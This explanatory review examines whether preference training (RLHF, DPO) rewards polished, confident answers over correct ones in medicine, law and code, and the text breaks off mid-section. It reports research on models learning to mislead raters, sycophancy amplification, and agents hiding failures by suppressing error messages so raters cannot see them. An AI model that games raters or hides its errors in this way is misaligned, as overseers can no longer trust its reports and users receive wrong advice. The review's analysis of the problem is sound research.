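# Whether preference training rewards apparent competence over correctness in law, medicine and code

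## How preference training works and what the question asks

In preference training, developers adjust a language model to human judgments of which answer is better. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind ChatGPT. Raters compare answers and pick one, and training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the ones they picked. The method suits tasks with no single right answer, such as writing a poem or a letter. Questions in law, medicine and programming often do have a right answer, but raters may be unable to identify it. The worry is that training then rewards apparent competence, meaning features such as confidence, fluency, length, structure and technical vocabulary that make an answer look right whether or not it is.

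Suppose a nurse asks a model for the treatment dose of enoxaparin, a blood thinner, for a 70 kg patient with a clot in the leg and severely impaired kidneys. One answer, two lines long, recommends 70 mg once a day because weak kidneys clear the drug slowly. The other has headings, explains how the drug works, lists the warning signs of bleeding and recommends 70 mg every twelve hours. That is the standard regimen, but it is double the daily dose the US label advises for this patient. A rater with five minutes and no training in pharmacy would see that the second answer is more thorough, but nothing on the screen would show that its dose is dangerous.

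### The pipeline, step by step

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a model that has learned only to continue text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, current version November 2026) traces the standard recipe to InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes that recipe in detail.

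**Fine-tuning on examples.** OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote the kind of answers it wanted. It then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. This step teaches the model to answer a question instead of continuing its text, and it influences the tone of the answers before preference training begins.

**Collecting preferences.** The contractors next ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise preferences, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Other projects show the rater two answers and a scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though developers commonly reduce the rating to a choice between A and B before training. The data also doesn't record whether the rater chose an answer for its accuracy or its neat headings. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer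 is only better than the alternatives, and all of them may be wrong.

**Fitting a reward model.** Raters cannot judge every answer the model will write during training, so developers train a second model to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score, r, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a probability:

P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

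If three in four raters pick the polished dosage answer, the odds are three to one, and the score gap that reproduces them is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. The scores could be 1.1 and 0, or 6.1 and 5, since only the gap counts. Training looks for the scores that make the observed choices most likely by minimising −log P, where P is the probability the scores give to a rater's choice. Here, −log P is 0.29 for each rater who chose the polished answer and 1.39 for the one who did not. The calculation doesn't include correctness, so if three in four raters make the same mistake, the best-fitting reward model reproduces it.

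**Optimising the language model.** The language model now writes answers to fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards whatever scores well. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point, so that the goal becomes:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

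KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The smaller β is, the further the model can move to increase its reward. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on answers like those it was trained on. Without this or a similar constraint, training leads to over-optimisation, in which the reward score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

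This goal has an exact solution. The ideal trained model gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. For the dosage question, that multiplies the odds of the polished answer over the plain one by 3 to the power 1/β. If the starting model is equally likely to write either answer, the trained model writes the polished one 75% of the time when β is 1, which matches the raters' split, and 90% of the time when β is 0.5. When β is 0.1, the odds are 59,049 to one. Real training stops short of this ideal, but the calculation shows how a majority among raters can become near-certainty in a model.

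**Doing without the reward model.** Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned that solution round. If the ideal model follows from the reward, the reward also follows from the model: it equals β × log(π/π₀), where π is the trained model's probability for an answer and π₀ the starting model's, plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Only gaps count, so the common term cancels, and developers can fit the language model to the pairs directly by minimising:

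−log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

Here σ(z) is 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Each update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with most weight on the pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is much simpler to run, and *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes it as a standard alternative for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. DPO does not protect against mistaken raters, because their choices remain the only training target. The reward that explains those choices is now implicit in the language model.

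### Where preference training stands in 2026

RLHF was the main method of post-training in 2022 and is now one stage among several. Developers also use verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check such as running a program's tests. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million preference pairs, then verifiable rewards on roughly 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1's recipe started with large-scale training on reasoning problems with checkable answers and added preference reward models near the end, alongside more of those problems. Several of the newest recipes train separate specialist models and distil them into one; DeepSeek V4 used more than ten. Rubric-based rewards, which score an answer against written criteria, extend the verifiable-reward approach to tasks that no program can check.

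The rater is now often a language model. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more and an AI-generated one less than a cent. He describes human preferences as noisy but low in bias and AI preferences as less noisy but more biased, so an AI rater's mistakes are more likely to be systematic.

None of this settles the question. Treatment plans and indemnity clauses have no equivalent of the test suites used to check code, so much of the training signal in medicine and law still has to come from someone's judgment. Lambert also describes preference training as largely about style. If he is right, this stage mainly affects the features that make an answer seem competent, and it could change how confident the model's errors sound without changing how often it makes them.

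### Correctness, the rater's judgment and the reward model's estimate

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that talk of "human feedback" conflates. Correctness is whether the answer is right by the best available standard, typically the verdict of experts without a time limit. The rater's judgment is what one person concludes in the minutes available. The reward model's estimate is an automatic prediction of that judgment, and RLHF optimises only this estimate. In the enoxaparin case, the plain answer is correct, but most raters prefer the polished one and the reward model scores it 1.1 higher.

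Developers can fairly easily measure how closely a reward model's estimates match raters' judgments. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Its reward models predicted the choices of raters they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of other raters with 69.6% accuracy. These figures are respectable, but they don't measure whether the raters were right, because raters with the same blind spot can agree on a wrong answer.

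Measuring how far raters' judgments are from correctness requires an outside standard. For short Python programs, Wen and colleagues used a full set of tests, about 34 per problem. In their data, one rater's verdicts correlated with another's at 0.63. The raters' verdicts correlated at 0.59 with a deliberately crude proxy, whether the program passed the two simplest tests, but at only 0.49 with actual correctness. The close fit with the proxy is expected, since the researchers built it to imitate their raters, but it means that a model could please these raters by passing easy tests.

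This gap is wider in expert fields because raters can see signs of competence immediately but have to work to check correctness. To check the dose, a rater must know that kidney function matters and then look up the adjustment. A contract clause may depend on the governing law and on how courts have read similar wording, and a program may fail only on an input that nobody thought to try. These checks take time and training, and early preference training did not select for either. OpenAI screened its contractors for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and for skill at spotting harmful output. Its stated aims did not include professional knowledge. That was reasonable for its purposes, since open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts.

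There is also some confusion about what a rater is for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' judgment to new cases, raters who supply evidence about facts, and raters who exercise authority as representatives of the public. Only the second role makes sense for a dosage question, and it normally requires some kind of credential. Raters can't tell from the question "Which answer do you prefer?" which role they are meant to take. Credentials may not be enough, because a pharmacist with three minutes can fall back on the same cues as anyone else. In parts of medicine and law, experts disagree, so "correct" can mean only what a panel decided.

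### Three claims and the evidence each one needs

The suspicion that preference training rewards apparent competence over correctness combines three claims: that raters reward appearance, that training amplifies this, and that expertise corrects it. Each could be true without the others. For instance, polish and accuracy often go together, so raters who are swayed by polish might still steer a model towards better answers overall. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Some of the improvement may come from the example answers InstructGPT was also trained on, but the results are evidence against the idea that imperfect raters must produce a less truthful model.

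To show that raters reward appearance, a researcher has to know which answers are correct and vary their appearance independently of correctness. Showing that raters tend to choose longer answers is not enough, because longer answers may contain more correct information. The most informative measure is the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept as correct. These experiments test people, so they don't show what a model would learn from the raters' judgments.

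Testing the claim that **training amplifies this** means comparing the same model before and after preference training. Wen and colleagues gave both versions the same questions, did not tell raters which version had written each answer, and checked correctness separately. If approval rises and correctness does not, training has widened the gap. They also calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both versions got wrong, so that a change in which questions the model failed could not explain the result. Tests of reward models alone are weaker evidence. A reward model that scores confident wording higher creates an incentive to use it, but how much the language model's writing changes depends on the drift penalty, the length of training and what the model could already write.

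Testing whether expert raters correct the bias toward apparent competence takes two comparisons. The first has experts and non-experts judge the same answers under the same conditions, and checks their judgments against a standard independent of both groups. The second trains models on each group's preferences and compares the models. Even if experts judge better, their preferences may not produce a better model, because the training data record only which of two answers they chose. Wen and colleagues did not vary their raters' ability, so their experiment cannot show whether expertise helps.

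Audits are the most common evidence in the professions and the easiest to overinterpret. When a panel of doctors finds confident errors in a chatbot's answers, the audit shows roughly how often such errors occur, but not whether preference training caused them. The model may have picked up its assured tone from its initial training text or from the example answers, or it may lack the relevant fact. Lambert makes a similar point about the chat models of 2023 that refused harmless requests, such as how to "kill" a Linux process. Many people blamed RLHF, but he points to the developers' data guidelines and to deployment settings such as the standing instructions given to the model. Reviewers could identify the cause only if they also had the same model from before preference training, and companies that sell chatbots generally release only the finished product.

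## What theory predicts when a model is trained on an imperfect judge

Audits of finished chatbots cannot isolate the effect of preference training, but if we know how raters choose and how often the starting model gives each kind of answer, we can calculate how often an ideally trained model would give each kind. By this calculation, raters who overvalue polish can still make a model more accurate, although they also make its remaining errors more convincing. Under less favourable conditions, they make the model less accurate.

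### Why the optimum is exact

With π* for the ideal trained model and π₀ for the starting one, the solution given in the previous section is:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers. Solving for r(y), the same step that underlies DPO, and putting the result into the training goal gives, for any model π:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

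The first term on the right does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical, so the goal is highest when π equals π*.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, proved that preference training never lowers the chance that an answer clears any given quality threshold when the reward equals the probability that the answer is acceptable. He also found that when the reward departs from true quality, training can amplify the error.

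### Better accuracy, more convincing errors

Suppose the reward adds 0.5 for correctness and 1 for polish. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters pick a correct answer over an equally polished wrong one 62% of the time, and a polished answer over an equally correct plain one 73% of the time. They pick a polished wrong answer over a plain correct one 62% of the time.

Before training, the model is right half the time, and 40% of its answers are polished whether they are right or wrong. With β = 0.5, the optimum is:

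| Answer | Reward | Multiplier, exp(r/β) | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 0.5 | 2.7 | 30% | 12% |
| Correct, polished | 1.5 | 20.1 | 20% | 61% |
| Wrong, plain | 0 | 1 | 30% | 5% |
| Wrong, polished | 1 | 7.4 | 20% | 22% |

Correct answers rise from 50% to about 73%. The raters' weak preference for correctness is enough because polish is equally common among right and wrong answers, so rewarding it favours neither. However, the share of wrong answers that are polished rises from 40% to about 83%. Someone who double-checks only plain answers would have accepted 20 wrong answers in every 100 before training and would accept 22 afterwards, even though the model makes far fewer mistakes.

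### When accuracy itself falls

Polish may also be correlated with error. A model that lacks the relevant fact can still write fluent generalities, while the right answer may be short or full of qualifications. Suppose 40% of answers start out correct and plain, 10% correct and polished, 10% wrong and plain, and 40% wrong and polished. Suppose raters are also worse at recognising correctness, so that c = 0.25, with s and β as before. Training then reduces correct answers from 50% to about 38% of the model's answers and raises polished wrong ones from 40% to 60%.

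The general condition needs two more quantities: p_C, the share of correct answers that are polished, and p_W, the share of wrong answers that are. Training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by:

exp(c/β) × [1 − p_C + p_C × exp(s/β)] / [1 − p_W + p_W × exp(s/β)]

Accuracy falls when this product is below one. The first factor measures how well raters recognise correctness. The fraction measures the effect of polish, and is below one whenever polish is more common among wrong answers than among correct ones. In the second example, the product is 1.65 × 0.37 ≈ 0.61. Keeping accuracy at 50% would require a c of about 0.49, nearly double its value in the example. When optimisation is weak (β is large), the condition reduces to c < s × (p_W − p_C).

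The starting model therefore matters as much as the raters do. If the raters from the second example trained the model from the first, accuracy would rise to 62%. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) proved a related result about reward models corrected for one bias. They constructed four starting models for which training with the same corrected reward model leads to outcomes ranging from a clean improvement to a loss of true quality. Every score a developer could compute on a fixed set of test answers was identical in the four cases. A reward model's benchmark score therefore cannot guarantee that the reward model will improve a particular language model.

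Stronger optimisation can also raise accuracy. At β = 0.1, accuracy in the second example climbs to about 75%, because answers that are both correct and polished earn the highest reward and eventually become the most common. This recovery happens only if the starting model can write such answers. The right answer to a legal question may be that the courts disagree, which may be hard to make sound as assured as a confident mistake. If none of the correct answers is polished and s is greater than c, stronger optimisation pushes accuracy towards zero.

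### The general condition for amplifying a bias

The same reasoning applies to any feature of an answer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used it to study sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) among those answers, and m₀ the average among the answers that correct the user. At the optimum:

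change in the share of agreeing answers = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Training makes the model more sycophantic on that prompt if and only if m₁ is greater than m₀. Equivalently, agreement must have a positive covariance with exp(r/β) across the starting model's answers. When optimisation is weak, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. As β falls and optimisation gets stronger, a few answers with extremely high rewards can dominate the average of the exponentials, so the direction of the effect can reverse.

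Because of the factor p(1 − p), the damage is greatest on questions where the model is uncertain. The factor is close to zero when the starting model almost always or almost never corrects the user. The same pattern holds for accuracy in the second example. If that model had started out 98% correct, with the same pattern of polish and the same raters, its accuracy would have fallen by only about one percentage point.

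Shapira and colleagues then traced the reward gap to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create it. If the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer are positive when averaged over these pairs, the reward model will favour agreement on average. The average can be negative even when raters choose agreement in most comparisons, because a few agreeing answers that they strongly reject can outweigh many that they mildly prefer. For example, if raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, they choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons. The average log-odds are still slightly negative, so weak optimisation would reduce sycophancy.

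This link from raters to reward is exact only if the raters' choices fit the reward model's formula. If they don't, the bias has to exceed a margin that depends on how badly the formula fits.

The researchers tested how often the condition holds by adding a user's mistaken belief to questions with known answers. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers agreeing with the belief and 64 correcting it, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then sampled several answers from a language model and kept the one with the highest score (best-of-n). As the condition predicted, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others, so on most prompts the change was towards the truth. The 30–40% figure describes reward models, not how often chatbots agree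 with false beliefs, because the researchers fixed the number of agreeing and correcting answers.

### Over-optimisation and how it scales

These calculations take the reward as given. In practice, developers estimate it from a limited number of comparisons, and the language model then moves towards answers unlike those in those comparisons. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

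Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure the effect in detail. Human comparisons were too expensive for the number of runs they needed, so a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the raters. They used its choices to train smaller reward models, optimised language models against these, and tracked both scores. The smaller model's score tended to keep rising. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, following these curves:

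best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to each method and reward model. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at d = exp(a/b − 1), so a smaller b means developers can optimise further before quality declines. Larger reward models had smaller values of b. More data generally helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. The drift penalty gave no better trade-off than stopping training early, although the researchers warned that this could depend on their settings.

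Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall in true quality to features that track quality in the training data but not beyond it. For example, longer answers may be better among those that raters compared, and the reward model may then keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Random error in the reward model cannot explain the fall. If the model's score were true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable, half of any gain in the score would be real and true quality would keep rising.

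*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the over-optimisation curve found for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for length did not fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far developers can safely optimise with a given amount of data. They proved that, in a simplified model, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as:

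√min(log M, K)

In theory, developers should let the permitted KL divergence, K, grow in line with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If K is smaller, they miss possible improvement, and if it is larger, they risk over-optimisation. When data is the limiting factor, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 40%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted dependence on M fitted the results closely. It still held, with a slightly looser fit, when random noise had reversed about a third of the labels.

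All three studies use another model's judgment as the standard of quality, so they measure how far a reward model departs from its rater, not how far the rater departs from the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, noting that people may choose answers that only appear to match what they want. A bigger reward model and more comparisons reduce the reward model's departures from its rater, but they would also make it reproduce the rater's mistakes more faithfully.

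### Raters who see only part of the work

Sometimes even an expert rater can't see everything needed to judge the work. A coding agent may run dozens of commands while the rater reads only a log of the output. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses preference training in this situation. In its model, the rater sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and judges the work by its expected value under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, training then maximises how good the work looks to this rater (J_obs), which can differ from how good it is (J).

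The gap between the two has a simple form:

J_obs − J = average overestimation − average underestimation

A model that maximises appearance looks better than one that maximises true value but is worse, assuming that neither is best on both measures. Its apparent value minus its true value is therefore larger, which means that the rater overestimates its work more, underestimates it less, or both. Lang and colleagues defined one failure for greater overestimation and another for reduced underestimation.

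A model shows deceptive inflation when its work looks better to the rater than the truly best model's work, and the rater overestimates it by more. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. In one example, an agent has to install graphics software and can add a command that suppresses error messages. Suppose the rater values a visible failure at −4, a hidden failure at −6 and no attempt at 0. If the log is silent, the rater suspects a hidden failure with probability q and otherwise assumes that the agent did not try, so the rater values silence at −6q on average. That is better than −4 whenever q is below two thirds. In that case, training rewards the agent for hiding its failures, even though the rater considers hidden failures worse than visible ones.

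Overjustification occurs when a model's work is worth less than the truly best model's, but the rater underestimates it by a smaller amount. Suppose a second agent installs a package that normally produces no message when it succeeds. A sceptical rater assumes from the silence that the agent skipped the job. The agent can avoid this by printing a long log that the rater would prefer not to read, and training may reward it for doing so. The equivalent in professional work would be a memo padded with citations to show that its author had done the research.

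If answers are either right or wrong and raters either accept or reject them, overestimation means accepting a wrong answer (a false positive) and underestimation means rejecting a correct one. If approval rises while accuracy stays the same, raters must be accepting more wrong answers, rejecting fewer correct ones, or both. Wen and colleagues later measured this in an experiment.

The theorem assumes that what the rater sees depends only on what happened, with no randomness, and that the rater judges it competently. A doctor who skims an answer doesn't quite fit these assumptions, though the arithmetic still applies if "what the rater sees" means what the rater takes in. More time or training may fix the skimming, but raters need access to the full record to catch suppressed errors.

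In principle, developers could also correct for the missing information by modelling what raters believe. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations. Standard training failed in all four, and the corrected version found the best behaviour in three. In the other, the agent still hid its errors because the raters' choices could not rule out a reward for hiding them. The method also requires developers to know the raters' beliefs exactly or almost exactly, which is unrealistic outside a simulation.

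### How far the assumptions hold

The worked examples use the same c and s throughout. Real raters recognise some errors more easily than others, so c should be high on easy questions and close to zero on hard ones. With c at zero, accuracy in the second example falls to 27%. Average accuracy could therefore rise while accuracy on the hardest questions, where users most need help, falls.

Raters' biases may also change over time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift what raters reward. Independent shifts centred on a stable preference would average out, but neither averaging nor a majority vote would remove a shift that many raters share, so it would enter the reward model. They propose a plan for testing this hypothesis but present no data of their own.

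A second assumption is that the model learns whether it is right only from the rater's opinion. If the second example adds an independent check, in the form of a perfect test suite that gives every correct answer one extra point of reward, accuracy rises to 82% instead of falling to 38%. However, 97% of wrong answers are polished with or without the check, because no wrong answer receives the extra point. An imperfect test suite would also reward any wrong answers that pass it. Shapira and colleagues note that a bias towards wrong answers in such a check is a specification fault, whereas in preference training it reflects what raters prefer.

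The formula also assumes that training reaches its optimum. Developers usually stop well short of that, and the predicted harm may then be too small to detect. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a strong public reward model. The Llama model's stated confidence and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, stayed at their starting levels. This is a counterexample to the claim that overconfidence is inevitable, but a result from one small model cannot show that preference training is generally harmless.

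The harm appeared when the researchers tried to remove a different bias by penalizing length. At the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (word fragments), stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. A likely reason is that a length penalty discourages hedging, since qualifications take up space. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, and none had measured how confident the model sounded after training with the correction.

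## Experiments on what non-expert raters reward

The worked examples in the previous section assumed that raters give some weight to correctness but more to polish. Experiments on lay raters broadly support this. Lay raters miss most factual errors, seem to miss more when an answer sounds confident, and give higher scores to longer answers. However, few of these studies checked whether the preferred answers were correct, and some of the apparent preference for style may be a preference for answers that contain more information.

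### How much factual errors count in an overall score

Much of this evidence goes back to an experiment in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). Crowdworkers recruited through Prolific judged 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Language models wrote most of these texts, and people wrote the rest. One group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A different group checked for ten kinds of error: harmful content, poor grammar, claims to abilities a chatbot lacks, repetition, needless refusal, wrong formatting, irrelevance, factual error, misrepresentation of the request, and self-contradiction.

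The researchers then estimated how many points each type of error took off the overall score. They used Lasso regression, which sets the weights of weak predictors to zero, and it kept six of the ten types. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score the most, while factual errors and misrepresentations lowered it much less. The types with zero weight were also the rarest, so the result doesn't mean that raters would tolerate harmful content.

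Refusals are easier to spot than factual errors. Agreement between raters was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement. The people who gave overall scores were not asked to look for errors, so they may have missed the factual ones. They may instead have noticed them and not minded. The regression cannot distinguish these explanations.

Raters also had little time. The researchers paid £0.60 for checking a pair of texts for errors, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, so the median rater spent under three minutes on each pair. The instructions asked raters to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but three minutes allows little fact-checking.

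As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some texts that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored these below the other text in the pair more than 97% of the time, so they were clearly reading. But they also marked these texts as containing more factual errors, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request, which means an accurate summary of the wrong article should have counted as accurate. The researchers suspect that raters form an early impression of an answer, which then affects how they judge each separate quality. If so, even when raters are asked directly about accuracy, their ratings will partly reflect how much they like the answer overall.

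### Assertive answers and missed errors

In a second experiment, the same researchers gave five models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or unsure, or to use complex or simple language. They collected 1,500 answers, including some written without these instructions. Separate groups of crowdworkers scored the answers' quality, marked errors, and rated assertiveness and complexity. Because the instructions might have changed how many errors the answers contained, the researchers checked 300 answers themselves and used their own verdicts as the standard.

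The last column below shows the smallest share of faulty answers the crowd could have missed, calculated from the two error rates and assuming that the researchers' sample was typical. The true share would be higher if some of the errors the crowd marked were not real.

| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to the crowd | According to the researchers | Minimum share of faulty answers missed |
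|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 76% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 80% |

For factual errors, the crowd's false positive rate was at least 91% on assertive answers. The rate was lower on cautious answers, but this may be because a hesitant tone made raters more suspicious, not because they judged those answers better. The crowd marked more errors in cautious answers than in answers written without an instruction, while the researchers found fewer.

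These figures have several weaknesses. The "experts" were the three authors, who knew the hypothesis and acknowledged that their ratings were not strictly unbiased. The 300 answers covered five conditions, about 60 each, so each of the researchers' error rates rests on roughly 6 to 15 faulty answers. Differences between those rates could easily be due to chance, although the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too wide for that. The researchers also combined several raters' marks by taking the most common verdict. This would hide an error that only one rater in four noticed, so individual raters may have done better than the crowd figures suggest. The table also leaves out refusals, which rose from 3.5% of answers to 24% under the cautious instruction.

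Complex language did not have the same effect as an assertive tone. The crowd raters found about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones, while the researchers found fewer in the complex answers. In this sample, complex answers were, if anything, more likely to be right. Features that make an answer seem competent can therefore relate differently to correctness, and a result for one feature is weak evidence about the others.

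The assertive answers probably contained more errors than the cautious ones, partly because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. If a model wrote both kinds equally often, with the error rates in the table, about 66% of its wrong answers would be assertive, compared with 46% of its correct ones. By the condition in the previous section, weak optimisation would then reduce accuracy if the reward for correctness were less than a fifth of the reward for assertiveness. The experiment did not measure the two rewards on a common scale, so it cannot show whether real raters reward correctness that little.

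Overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. The researchers pointed out that the direction of causation is unclear, because raters may prefer assertive answers or may perceive good answers as assertive. The hidden instructions to sound assertive or cautious provide some causal evidence. Answers written to sound assertive scored slightly higher than those written without an instruction, and answers written to sound cautious scored lowest. But the instructions changed the content as well as the tone, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sounding confident.

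Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. Command 52B, a Cohere model tuned on preference scores without RLHF, sounded less assertive for its quality. The researchers called this preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness faster than quality. Because the models differed in size, data and developer, this evidence is much weaker than a comparison of one model before and after training. The results do show that an answer can score well without sounding very confident.

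### Lay readers of legal advice

None of those texts required professional knowledge. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) tested how lay people respond to legal advice. They wrote 18 short questions on UK traffic, planning and property law, modelled on posts to a Reddit forum. ChatGPT-4o answered each question, and so did one of three lawyers with expertise in the area. Each participant read nine answers from ChatGPT-4o and nine from the lawyers, and rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

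When the researchers hid the source, participants gave the AI's advice an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. A second experiment with 78 new participants found the same preference, at 7.08 to 6.82. Participants who knew the source gave averages of 7.42 and 7.30, which is not a significant difference. The evidence that participants preferred the AI's advice when the source was hidden is stronger than the evidence that disclosure removes this preference. The researchers' Bayes factor for a difference between the two conditions was 1.58, which is weak evidence because it means the data were only about one and a half times as likely if the conditions differed as if they did not.

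In a third experiment, 110 people tried to tell which texts a lawyer had written. They did slightly better than chance. Given one text by a lawyer and one from the other source, they would rank the lawyer's as more lawyer-like about 59% of the time. The readers in the first two experiments may therefore have had some sense of the source without being told.

Length cannot explain why readers preferred the AI's advice, since its answers averaged 124 words and the lawyers' 170. The AI's answers were also harder to read, scoring 72 on the Lix readability index against the lawyers' 57. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. They also note that lawyers tend to hedge and set out both sides, while language models often sound overconfident. They did not test either explanation.

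Nobody checked whether the advice was right, so the study does not show that people preferred worse advice. In one example, a homeowner asks about a metal fence after the council refused planning permission and insisted on plain timber. The AI recommends complying and cites two Acts of Parliament. The lawyer replies that a fence within the height limits needs no permission, and that the rules don't restrict its colour or material unless the property is listed or in a conservation area or national park. Both answers are fluent and cite legislation, but a homeowner who acted on the wrong one could give up the fence needlessly or face enforcement action.

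Participants had little time to notice such differences. The median participant finished the first experiment in just under 15 minutes, or about 45 seconds per case. The comparison also depends on only three lawyers, one of whom co-wrote the study. All three wrote for free in a format that lawyers rarely use, and other lawyers might have scored higher.

### Warmth, conversation and persuasion

Warmth and a conversational style, like confidence, can affect how much people trust an answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied people who used a chatbot to look for information and could check its answers. A warm tone made participants more likely to agree with incorrect answers. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports a similar finding from an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar.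 A more conversational chatbot weakened people's usual suspicion that machines lack intuition, even when its information was badly wrong.

These experiments measured whether people believed an answer, not whether they would choose it over another. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) also asked people to rate the model. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model either to argue for the theory or to debunk it, and allowed it to lie. Participants rated the model as more informative and more collaborative when it argued for the theory than when it debunked it.

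A developer who trained on those ratings would be rewarding misinformation. But the ratings don't show that people like falsehoods as such, because the two versions of the model made different arguments, and a case for a conspiracy may contain more that is new to the listener. The researchers also found that later corrections reversed the effect on belief, and that telling the model to give only accurate information made its case for the conspiracy far less persuasive. Falsehood seems to have helped the model because it could choose from more arguments, and participants couldn't quickly tell which ones were invented.

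### What raters say they want and what they score highly

If raters reward style, they might do so because they value it or because they use it to judge other qualities. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 that covers 1,396 people living in 35 countries. Participants first said how important various qualities of an AI answer were to them. They then held several conversations. Up to four models answered the opening prompt of each conversation, and participants scored every answer from 1 to 100.

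Participants said that they cared about substance. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave "factual and informative" answers an average importance of 88.7, just behind helpful and relevant ones at 89.6. The survey did not ask about length or layout. To find out what participants actually rewarded, the researchers fitted this model to 29,347 answers:

rating = conversation baseline + Σ (weight × feature) + model effect + position effect + error

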